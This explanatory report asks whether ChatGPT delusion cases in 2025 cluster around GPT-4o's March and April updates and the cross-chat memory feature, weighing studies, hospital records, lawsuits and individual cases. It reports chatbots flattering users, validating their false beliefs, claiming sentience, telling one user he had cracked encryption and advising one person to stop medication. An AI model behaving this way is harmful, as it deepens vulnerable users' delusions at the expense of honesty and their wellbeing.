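# Did ChatGPT delusion cases cluster around GPT-4o's sycophancy update and cross-chat memory?

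## What changed in ChatGPT during 2025, and what counts as a case?

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write plausible replies. OpenAI changes that model several times a year. During 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and support groups described people who, after long stretches of conversation with ChatGPT, held beliefs that led to the loss of their jobs or marriages. Some believed that the chatbot was conscious. Others thought they had made a great scientific discovery or had a mission to save the world.

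Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of harm that a support group had gathered. In most of the reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. The researchers noted that in April 2025 OpenAI admitted an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and also let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. They added that the pattern might only reflect growing use of chatbots. Choosing between these explanations requires precise dates for what OpenAI changed and for whom, and some agreement on what counts as a case.

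### One name, several models

"GPT-4o" refers to a series of models. OpenAI launched the first in May 2024 and kept retraining it under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new versions on August 12, September 3 and November 20, 2024, and on January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025. Some entries give almost no detail. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that the company could not tell them exactly how the replies differed.

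OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update involves new post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns from sample answers and from scores on its own replies. Someone who used GPT-4o in December 2024 was therefore talking to a different model from someone who used it in April 2025. OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

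The calendar below draws mainly on those notes and on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Plus and Pro are paid plans for individuals; Team, Business, Enterprise and Edu are plans for organisations. "Europe" means the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which OpenAI treated as one group when it released memory features.

| Date | Change | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | Plus and Team first; free users with a message limit; Enterprise later |
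| January 29, 2025 | GPT-4o update: fresher knowledge, more emoji | ChatGPT users; OpenAI names no plan or country |
| March 27, 2025 | GPT-4o update: a more "intuitive" and "collaborative" model | ChatGPT users; OpenAI names no plan or country |
| April 10, 2025 | Cross-chat memory | Pro, then Plus, outside Europe |
| April 24–25, 2025 | The April 25 update to GPT-4o | ChatGPT users; OpenAI names no plan or country |
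| April 28–29, 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the April 25 update | Everyone who had received it |
| April 30, 2025 | GPT-4o fully replaces the older GPT-4 | Anyone still choosing GPT-4 in ChatGPT |
| May 8, 2025 | Cross-chat memory reaches Europe | Plus and Pro; off until the user turns it on |
| June 3, 2025 | A lighter form of cross-chat memory | Free users; automatic outside Europe if they had memory on, by choice in Europe |
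| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default and GPT-4o disappears from the menu | Free, Plus, Pro and Team worldwide, gradually; Enterprise and Edu later |
| August 12, 2025 | GPT-4o returns as an option | All paid users |
| August 15, 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5's default personality warmer | ChatGPT users; OpenAI names no plan or country |
| October 3, 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 Instant, the fast version, to recognise distress | ChatGPT users, gradually |
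| October 22, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant becomes the model for signed-out use | People who use ChatGPT without logging in |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | All plans, with an exception for organisations until April 3 |

Nobody had the April 25 update for much more than five days. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce its worst effects, and started a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. Users then went back to the previous version, presumably the one from March 27, since the release notes list nothing between then and April 25. The notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o before GPT-5 arrived, only a May 12 fix to help it call the image tool. As far as the public record shows, the GPT-4o that people used from May to early August was the late-March model. The record may have gaps, because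 OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the April update and had put too little about it in the notes.

The problem in April was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. A new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. Researchers measure sycophancy in quite different ways. A popular definition, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), is a preference for answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists tests for behaviors ranging from agreeing with false statements to taking the user's side in a personal quarrel.

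OpenAI has used "sycophancy" in both a narrow and a wide sense. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer that August, it defined sycophancy as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. Its longer post of May 2 also counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The wide sense is the useful one for delusions, because a model can help build a false theory in a sober tone and without compliments.

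GPT-5 did not replace GPT-4o on a single date. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that GPT-4o disappeared from consumer accounts without a notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for Plus users, and on August 12 it returned for all paying users. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement in January 2026, it said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The last access to GPT-4o, in custom chatbots for Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, ended on April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

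### Saved memories and cross-chat memory

ChatGPT had a form of memory well before April 2025. OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024 and had extended them to free users by that September. Saved memories are a short list of facts about the user, such as a name, a dietary preference or a planned trip. The model added to the list only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's 2026 retrospective, *Dreaming*, compared the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

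Cross-chat memory, introduced on April 10, 2025, works without the cue. A background process searches the user's chat history for what seems useful and keeps revising the result. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that ChatGPT may add relevant pieces of that material to a new conversation. The phrase "all your past conversations" in OpenAI's announcement describes what the process can draw on. The model does not receive every old transcript, and the help page warns that ChatGPT does not retain every detail.

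Suppose a user has spent a week working out a private theory of physics with ChatGPT. With saved memories alone, a new chat would start more or less blank unless the theory had been saved. Cross-chat memory can include the theory in the model's input from the start, perhaps along with the user's view of its importance.

Access came in stages, so researchers may be able to compare users with and without the feature. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which the company has updated as the feature grew, gives April 10, 2025 as the date for Plus and Pro users. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Pro users outside Europe got it first and that Plus users had to wait. In June, free users received a reduced version that offered short-term continuity between chats but not a long-term picture of the user. Users who had already opted out of memory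 remained opted out.

Changes to the model and to memory also overlapped in time. The April 25 update changed both GPT-4o's personality and when it saved memories.

### Spirals, cases and a disputed label

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false belief grows while the chatbot affirms or elaborates it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as extended interactions that lead users to high confidence in outlandish beliefs. The usual explanation is a loop in which the user brings up an idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes surer and returns with a larger claim. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) raises the alternative possibility that the chatbot's replies make little or no difference and the delusion would have developed in much the same way anyway.

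*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users. The researchers had a language model label each message and checked a sample by hand. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. One user went from discussing the drug DMT, psychiatric misdiagnosis and new discoveries in mathematics and physics to trying to found a church. All 19 logs came from people who reported harm, and the researchers dropped logs without signs of delusion, so the percentages describe delusional spirals and don't show how common such messages are in ordinary use.

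The press mostly calls this "AI psychosis", a popular label for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. No diagnostic manual recognises the term. Psychosis usually covers hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. The reported chatbot cases mostly involve delusions alone, so Moore and colleagues use the term "AI delusions", which describes a symptom rather than an illness.

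Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, set out both sides of the dispute over a recognised name. It could prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use, give researchers common criteria and let regulators log harms. But existing diagnoses may already have room for chatbot use as a trigger, and the label implies a causal link that nobody has proved. They settle on "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon. Other psychiatrists, including Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the popular phrase "AI psychosis". A December 2025 viewpoint, *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, uses it only as a description.

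A case here is a reported delusional spiral, whether or not a clinician has confirmed it. This definition is broad, and the totals depend heavily on who applies it. The Human Line Project, the support group that collected the reports Morrin and colleagues studied, had documented almost 300 cases by the time of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling*. Morrin's team started with 237 responses to the group's online form and kept 185 after removing duplicates and responses with too little detail. Raters with clinical experience judged delusions clearly present in 102 of the 185, and found that the chatbot had validated the belief in 50 of those 102.

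Only those 50 clearly fit the definition of a spiral. The true number could well be higher, because the accounts were brief and a relative may never have seen the chats. The raters often disagreed about whether a delusion was present. Their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Three dates for every case

The onset date is when the delusion or harm reportedly began. The report date is when somebody told a journalist, a clinic or a support group about it, and the publication date is when the case appeared in print.

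A case can be dated by when the delusion began, when someone reported it, or when a paper about it was published. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeper starts asking ChatGPT about tax rules in January 2025 and becomes convinced in late April that she and the chatbot have found a code hidden in bank statements. In September, her brother reads a newspaper story about similar people and fills in a support group's form. A research paper that includes her case comes out in June 2026. Her delusion began around the time of OpenAI's April changes, but her brother reported it a month after GPT-5 took over, and the paper came out after GPT-4o had been removed from ChatGPT.

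Real collections have the same problem. Morrin and colleagues used accounts from a form that collected responses between August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-5, and February 2, 2026. Sorting by report date would put all 185 accounts in the GPT-5 period, and only 86 gave an onset date that could be used instead.

Even an onset date can be unclear. The version of the form for relatives and friends has a free-text box labelled "When did this happen?", and the bookkeeper's brother could reasonably answer January, April or the month she lost her job. The form has a question about which platform the person used but none about the model version or memory setting, so anyone trying to connect a report to a particular change in ChatGPT has to work from the date.

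### Four candidate explanations

If the cases cluster in time, there are four main possible explanations. A model effect would mean that some versions of GPT-4o affirmed false beliefs more readily than earlier or later models, and so drew more users into delusional spirals. A memory effect would mean that cross-chat memory carried a delusion from one conversation into the next, so that opening a new chat no longer gave a fresh start. A reporting wave would mean that publicity or a new place to report increased the number of reports without any rise in the underlying events. Growth in use would raise the count even if chatbots were harmless, because some people would have a psychotic episode anyway (the base rate), and a larger audience includes more of them.

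All four can be partly true, and they can reinforce one another. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory had in some cases worsened the effects of sycophancy, but said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

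## Do the reported cases begin at about the same time?

The reported cases probably do begin at about the same time, but only loosely. Several sources suggest that unusually many of the known cases began in the spring and summer of 2025, but almost none of these sources can date the start more precisely. Most collections record when someone came forward. The few with evidence of when the delusions began rely on people's memories, timestamps or medical notes, each of which can be wrong for different reasons.

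### Dates from memory

The largest set of onset dates comes from the 185 Human Line Project reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Of these, 86 gave the month and year when the harm began (33 from people describing their own experience and 53 from relatives, partners or friends). The dates fell mostly in the second and third quarters of 2025. The text gives them only by quarter, and the months appear only in a supplementary chart.

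The two quarters, from April 1 to September 30, include the late-March version of GPT-4o, cross-chat memory, the April 25 update and nearly eight weeks of GPT-5. Cases would be concentrated in those quarters whether they spiked sharply in late April or occurred steadily from spring to autumn.

The other 99 reports have no onset date. "Largely concentrated" has to mean more than half, or at least 44 of the 86 dated reports. If every undated report belonged to some other period, the two quarters could account for as few as 44 of all 185 reports, or 24%. That extreme case is probably false, but the paper doesn't compare the dated reports with the undated ones, so the undated ones could still be less concentrated in those two quarters.

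The one way the dated reports differ from the rest is that they are more often second-hand. About 59% of second-hand reports had a date, against 35% of first-hand ones. Second-hand reports also named ChatGPT more often (79% against 58%) and described delusions more often (62% against 48%), so the dated reports probably include a larger share of ChatGPT delusion cases than the undated ones. But most of the dates come from onlookers, such as a wife or brother, who may well date the trouble from when it became visible at home, weeks after it began in the chats.

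The dates also mark the start of "harm", which is broader than delusion. A person might report isolation or compulsive use without ever having held a false belief. When judging whether a delusion was present, the two raters agreed on only 70.8% of the reports, and a third settled the disagreements. The paper gives no agreement rate for the dates.

ChatGPT accounts for 126 of the 185 reports (68.1%). Others include 15 about Character.AI, 8 about Google's Gemini and 7 about Anthropic's Claude. The text doesn't break down the onset dates by chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the reports about other chatbots cluster in the same months as the ChatGPT reports. If they do, part of the pattern must have another source, because an update to GPT-4o cannot explain harm that began on Character.AI.

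The 64 people who said how long they had used a chatbot reported a median of 12 months. The form closed on February 2, 2026, so at least half of them had started by early February 2025, before the April changes. Nearly all 64 were describing their own experience, though, while most of the onset dates come from other people's accounts.

Morrin and colleagues call the findings preliminary signal detection. They note that the respondents chose to report, that nobody could verify a diagnosis and that the support group collected the data without a hypothesis. Morrin and his co-author Thomas Pollak have OpenAI funding for other mental health research, while another co-author, Etienne Brisson, runs the Human Line Project, so any bias from these interests would run in opposite directions. The researchers state that OpenAI had no role in the study and that the support group received no fee for the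 data.

### Dates recorded at the time

Online posts and chat logs are useful here because their timestamps don't depend on anyone's memory. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit, to learn what was happening between chatbots and users with supposed chatbot psychosis. She found a recurring type of AI "persona", a named character that the model keeps up across conversations. These personas presented themselves as newly awakened and constantly returned to spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez saw almost nothing of the pattern before January 2025, a few examples in the first months of the year, and then a surge at the start of April.

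Lopez dates the turn more exactly than any other source, but she was not tracking psychosis. She considers it the exception among these users and accepts that some psychosis cases came earlier. Many of the accounts would still qualify as delusional spirals, because she thinks most of the personas reinforced a user's false beliefs. The survey is therefore relevant to timing, but the April surge is not evidence of a surge in psychotic illness.

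The survey is also informal. Lopez gives no monthly account numbers and no rule for which accounts she included, so readers have only her impression of how steep the rise was. The date on a Reddit post can also be later than the event it describes. Her typical user had an "awakening" in early or mid April and announced it on Reddit in May. She then describes joint projects in June and accounts that post almost nothing but AI-written text by July, but she warns that the timing varies and that she ordered some of it for the sake of the story.

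These accounts are also hard to treat as separate cases because users shared "seed" prompts, short texts designed to bring out a persona of this kind. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the conversation had often begun with one. She tried some on GPT-5, and about half worked. A practice that spreads through a few forums can surge without any change to the product. Lopez attributes the surge to the March 27 update to GPT-4o, but the surge alone doesn't establish that.

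Full chat logs should give better evidence of when a delusion began, because they record it as it develops. An official ChatGPT export includes the time of every message and the model that wrote each reply. These data are incomplete for the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, because some users sent PDF or Word files. The paper's participant table gives time spans for 11 logs, ranging from 346 to 1,006 days, but no calendar dates. It also shows how far into each user's history the longest conversation fell, but only as a fraction.

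Volunteers submitted their logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. A log that covered 346 days and ended on January 31, 2026 would have begun on February 19, 2025. The Human Line Project supplied some logs separately, but if those also arrived by January 31, all 11 users were already talking to ChatGPT before OpenAI changed anything that spring. The spans of the logs don't show when the users became deluded.

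The model names reveal little about when the delusions began. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%. GPT-4o was the default from 2024 until August 2025, so people who used ChatGPT heavily in that period would be expected to have a high share of GPT-4o chats whether their delusions began in June 2024 or June 2025. The general label also doesn't show which version of GPT-4o was answering. In one user's log, GPT-5 accounted for 71.1% of the messages with a known model.

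Moore and colleagues labelled each message for delusional content. A researcher could use the first such message in each of the 11 timestamped logs as an onset date, subject to labelling errors, and compare it to the day with the dates of OpenAI's updates. These would be better onset dates than any now in print, but eleven would be too few to settle the question, and they would come from people who contacted researchers, journalists or a support group in late 2025.

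In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal analysed a much larger set of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online since May 2023. According to the passage quoted on Slashdot, its reporters reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and identified dozens with delusional features. Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT* describes one of them, in which a gas station worker spent five hours inventing a physics theory called "The Orion Equation". Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis* recounts that when the user wanted a break and spoke of going crazy, ChatGPT replied that great ideas had often come from outside the academic system.

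This archive reaches back almost two years before the spring of 2025, so it would allow a before-and-after comparison that the support group's form and the Stanford logs cannot offer in the same way. However, Landymore's account gives only a total for the whole period. A time series would require monthly counts of both delusional chats and all shared chats, since a rise in sharing would raise both. The focus on long chats could also distort the comparison. If very long conversations became more common in 2025, reporters who picked the longest would have read more from 2025 even if the share of delusional ones among them had never changed.

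### Hospital notes and newspaper counts

Hospital records are a useful check on self-selected reports because doctors write notes regardless of press coverage of chatbots. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the behavioural health notes of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes for 15 of the 28 cases.

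Twenty-four of the 28 interactions were recorded after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That is about one a month, compared with roughly one every four months before. But the study doesn't give separate counts for before and after spring 2025, so the 24 could be clustered in the middle of that year or spread evenly over two years of rising use.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, and their treatment teams recorded the chatbot use when they first presented to psychiatric services with psychotic symptoms. Those notes were probably written fairly soon after onset, at least compared with a form that a relative fills in months later. Counting the 17 cases by quarter would therefore be a useful test of the Human Line Project dates. The count would still miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots, and Bergson and colleagues list this uneven detection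 among the study's limits.

A Danish search of records from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, including 11 with delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a clear increase over time in notes about such use. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. The search stopped on June 12, 2025, so it could detect a rise in the spring but not whether the rise ended.

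The newspaper counts point to the same season, but less precisely. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The passage in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* places the problem in the spring and summer of 2025 but gives no dates for individual cases. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* reports that dozens of potential cases have emerged "since the spring". Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told the paper that he had treated 12 hospitalised patients and three outpatients. In both articles, cases may have begun in an earlier season than the one in which they surfaced.

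Some of the most striking figures measure how quickly people heard of the problem, not when cases began. *ChatgPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial warning of chatbot delusions rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. That August, Brisson told the Wall Street Journal that his group was hearing of almost one case a day.

### Signs from before April

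A report date still sets a latest possible date for onset, because nobody can report a delusion before it starts. Early reports are therefore more informative than late ones. A complaint from March 2025 rules out an onset after that month, while a complaint from December 2025 is consistent with an onset at any point in the previous year or more.

A few cases began early. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star, traces one of the first signs to March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of puzzling emails describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The writers felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Some may just have been enthusiastic, but their emails closely resemble the opening stage of many later cases,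 and they predate both cross-chat memory and the April 25 update.

Also in March, a mother complained about OpenAI to the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Her son had become delusional, and the chatbot had advised him to stop taking his medication and ignore his parents. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency, including hers, that blamed chatbots for causing or worsening delusions or paranoia.

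News coverage is unlikely to have prompted these reports. The earliest press story about ChatGPT-induced psychosis that *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found ran in Rolling Stone in May 2025, after the emails, the complaint and the early Reddit accounts. These reports are too few to measure a rise, but they show that the April changes cannot have started the phenomenon, as do the four Vanderbilt interactions that don't fall after the launch of GPT-4o. If the spring of 2025 was unusual, it was because cases that were already occurring occasionally became more common.

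### A rise, and perhaps a peak

For the cases to form a cluster, onsets have to rise and later fall. The evidence for the rise is reasonably good. Messages to OpenAI in March, Reddit posts in April and forms that relatives filled in months afterwards are very different sources, prone to different errors, and all of them fit an increase in the first half of 2025.

The evidence for a decline is much weaker. Lopez published in September 2025, too early to see one. The Danish search had stopped by then, and the Vanderbilt study does not divide the relevant period. The 86 dates from Morrin and colleagues are the only collection with published onset dates from both before and after the summer. This collection may undercount cases from the end of 2025 because it closed before people had recognised and reported them, a problem called right truncation. Recall errors could also make dates too early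 or too late.

The sources also overlap. Some of the 19 users in the Stanford study came through the Human Line Project, the same group that gathered the 185 reports, and some had given their logs to journalists. One person could appear in a newspaper investigation, a set of chat logs and a survey, and be mistaken for three separate cases from the same spring. Nobody has published a list of cases with these duplicates removed.

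Onsets therefore probably increased during the first half of 2025. They plausibly rose fastest in April, but the evidence for that month comes almost entirely from Lopez's reading of Reddit. Onsets may also have peaked in the middle of the year, but this is unproven. Any explanation that depends on the exact week, or on cases becoming rarer after the summer, needs separate evidence.

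## Which product change do the dates fit best?

The dates fit the March 27 version of GPT-4o best. They fit cross-chat memory, announced two weeks later, almost as well. They fit the April 25 update badly, although it has received much of the blame.

Each change would have produced a different pattern of onsets. If the April 25 update was the main cause, cases should have jumped in the last days of April and dropped back once OpenAI withdrew it. The March 27 version and cross-chat memory both stayed in place, so either one should have produced a lasting rise, starting in late March for the model and on April 10 for memory. Only Plus and Pro users outside Europe got memory in April, so if it was the main cause, free users should have shown no rise until June 3, apart from any who had taken part in tests.

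### Five days in April

According to the New York Times investigation into OpenAI, the company's engineers built many candidate versions of the April 25 update and tested a handful of them on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH despite objections from the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, which said it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

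That makes HH an obvious candidate, but its dates fit poorly. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after the release, while the reported onsets run through the spring and summer. Some people had HH earlier, through the tests, but OpenAI says such tests cover a small number of users.

Five days of extravagant praise might still have convinced someone that a private theory was sound, and they could have kept believing it after the update was withdrawn. It may also have worsened spirals that were already under way. eNCA's *'I applied to be pope'* reports that the experiences of two users, Millar and Biesma, "escalated" after the April update. But neither possibility explains the cases that began in May.

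The clearest example is Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario who had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) dates the start of his spiral to May 6, a week after OpenAI finished the rollback. It began when he asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for him against OpenAI, reproduces a May 13 message in which ChatGPT assured him that he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys and was not hallucinating. His lawyers write that the "purported rollback" did not stop what happened to him.

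The rollback may not have removed the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to the late-March version, known internally as GG, and told users that its responses were "more balanced". But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the New York Times counts GG among them. The Times also reports that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

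GG, the March 27 version, was the default on about 128 of the 133 days between March 27 and August 7, and HH was the default on the other five. If GG was also sycophantic enough to draw people into delusions, sycophancy is still a good explanation for cases that began in May, June or July. GG would then bear most of the responsibility.

### A surge before memory and before HH

Lopez also suspects the March 27 version, based on different evidence. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she argues that the AI personas she was tracking multiplied right at the start of April, days after that release, more than a week before OpenAI announced cross-chat memory and over three weeks before HH. Neither later change could have caused a surge that had already begun, so she calls the March 27 update the likely "main culprit".

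A model released on March 27 could have produced visible cases by the first week of April, since Brooks went from asking about pi to believing he had a revolutionary theory within days. But the argument depends on dating the start of the surge to within about ten days. Only the March 27 version was in place on April 1, but memory could also explain a surge that began on April 12.

Lopez dates the typical "awakening" only to early to mid April, a span that includes April 10. A surge of new users in late March could also explain more cases in early April.

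Lopez's argument for March 27 is about the spread of the personas, and she still gives memory an important role in psychosis. In a footnote, she attributes the frequent overlap between the personas and psychosis to a shared cause, the April 10 memory update.

Some cases don't fit any of the three changes. Lopez mentions a man who appears to have used only DeepSeek, a rival chatbot, from the beginning of April. One case is weak evidence, but no update to ChatGPT can have changed DeepSeek's replies. OpenAI's leaders also received puzzling emails in March. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the New York Times that the emails drew attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Some probably arrived before March 27, which would point to the January 29 version or to a gradual change over several updates. The newspaper blames "a series of updates" rather than a single release.

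Some lawyers blame GPT-4o as a whole. Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* summarises the case of Joe Ceccanti, an early ChatGPT user whose delusions, according to his wife's lawyers, began after GPT-4o came out. If the original model was enough to cause the surge, cases should have risen from May 2024. Lopez found almost no sign of her pattern until January 2025, so the original model can't easily explain the surge, though it could explain individual cases.

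### The people who blame memory

Several people who went through a spiral, or watched one, date it to cross-chat memory. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer who had used ChatGPT for screenwriting almost daily for about a year and a half. In April 2025 she noticed its replies change. She asked how long they had been working on stories together, and ChatGPT answered a year and a half, but said it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer.

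ChatGPT then described thousands of past lives and a soulmate called Aven. Small went to meet Aven on a beach one evening that April, but nobody came. About a month later she waited for Aven at a bookstore, again on ChatGPT's advice, and her spiral ended there. Small believes many of the people she has since met in a support group began to spiral at the same time and for the same reason.

Her account fits cross-chat memory in that ChatGPT correctly answered a question about their shared history, which is easier with access to past conversations. But a saved memory could have supplied the same answer, and CBS News doesn't give the exact day of the exchange. The late-March model was also in place throughout April.

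Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes two men who compared dates by phone. One man's former wife believed she had found powerful spiritual entities inside ChatGPT, and the other man was losing his wife to a similar belief. When the first mentioned the date of the memory update, the second replied that it "aligns perfectly". This is weaker evidence than two independent dates, because people looking for a cause can easily fit a crisis to a date they have just heard.

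Other users told Dupré that after the memory update ChatGPT felt like a close friend who really knew them. Chad Nicholls spent about six months trying to build a therapeutic chatbot with ChatGPT's encouragement. He said he could find no logical explanation for feeling manipulated "other than the long-term memory". But Dupré notes that some people also point to the sycophantic update two weeks later.

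Lopez takes the users' accounts seriously and calls the April 10 change "another leading suspect", but she objects that the surge came first. She suggests that OpenAI may have been testing memory in the preceding weeks, which could explain the timing, though she doubts that it did so on a large enough scale.

OpenAI began testing cross-chat memory well before April. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests improved memory for ChatGPT as Google launches recall for Gemini* reproduces a mid-February 2025 notice inviting testers to let ChatGPT refer to past chats. TestingCatalog's *Improved ChatGPT memory feature reaches more users on mobile and desktop* reports that OpenAI had extended the test to a random selection of Plus and free users by February 22.

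Someone who became delusional in March could therefore have had an early form of cross-chat memory. But it is unknown how many people had it, so Lopez's doubt about scale still applies. A test that grew slowly from February would also fit a gradual rise in cases better than a sudden one in the first days of April, unless OpenAI greatly expanded it at the end of March.

Brooks's case suggests that cross-chat memory was not a necessary trigger. ChatGPT urged him to buy a subscription within a week of his first questions about mathematical theories, and he did, so he was apparently a free user when the spiral began. Free users had only saved memories that May, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in Willison (2025). Unless Brooks was one of the testers, his delusion took hold before he had cross-chat memory. The feature could still have strengthened it over the next two weeks.

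### Ten cases with dates

Individual cases give more detail than the quarterly figures. The earliest well-documented case is that of the uncle of Human Line Project founder Etienne Brisson. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports that in March 2025 the uncle emailed his family to say he had developed a sentient AI capable of love. He was in a psychiatric hospital by the end of the month and came home in mid-April. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he stayed three weeks, which puts his admission at around March 25 and the email before that.

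*The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, summarises press reports of two other cases under the names "Allyson" and "James". Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, describes how he came to believe he had discovered how to travel faster than light. Christian Faith Madison, an Alabama woman, died in June 2025. Her family claims that ChatGPT had fed her religious delusions, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic*.

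In the table, "January model" means the January 29 version of GPT-4o, and "March model" means the March 27 version. Users whose ChatGPT plan is unknown may or may not have had access to cross-chat memory.

| Person | First sign | Changes then in force | Paying user? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son of a woman who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission | By March 2025 | Probably the January model | Not reported | *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* |
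| Brisson's uncle | March 2025, before about the 25th | January model; perhaps the memory test | Not reported | Patriquin |
| "Allyson" | March or April 2025 | January model, then March model; perhaps memory | Not reported | Jutla and colleagues |
| Micky Small | April 2025 | March model; perhaps memory | Not reported | CBS News |
| Jacob Irwin | By April 2025 | March model; memory from April 10 | Yes, since March 2024 | Tech Justice Law Project |
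| Chad Nicholls | Spring 2025 | Probably the March model; perhaps memory | Not reported | CBS News |
| New York accountant who believed he lived in a simulation | By May 2025, after weeks of conversation | Probably the March model; perhaps the April 25 update and memory | Not reported | *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* |
| Allan Brooks | May 6, 2025 | March model, restored; saved memories only | Apparently not at first; subscribed soon afterwards | Tech Justice Law Project; Milton |
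| "James" | May 2025 | March model, restored; perhaps memory | Not reported | Jutla and colleagues |
| Christian Faith Madison | Between December 2024 and June 2025 | Unclear | Not reported | Dupré |

Brisson's uncle and the woman's son very probably became delusional before any of the three changes, though either could have been in the memory test. The Brooks and James cases began after OpenAI withdrew the April 25 update. No one's first sign of delusion clearly falls within the five days when that update was live. The update could have contributed to the cases of Irwin, Small or the accountant, but the dates give no particular reason to think so.

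No case definitely began between March 27 and April 10. A cluster of precisely dated cases in those two weeks would point to the new model rather than the new memory, because most users had the model but not yet the memory. Irwin's case, dated only "by April", and Allyson's, with conversations in March and April, might have begun then, but the dates are too imprecise to tell.

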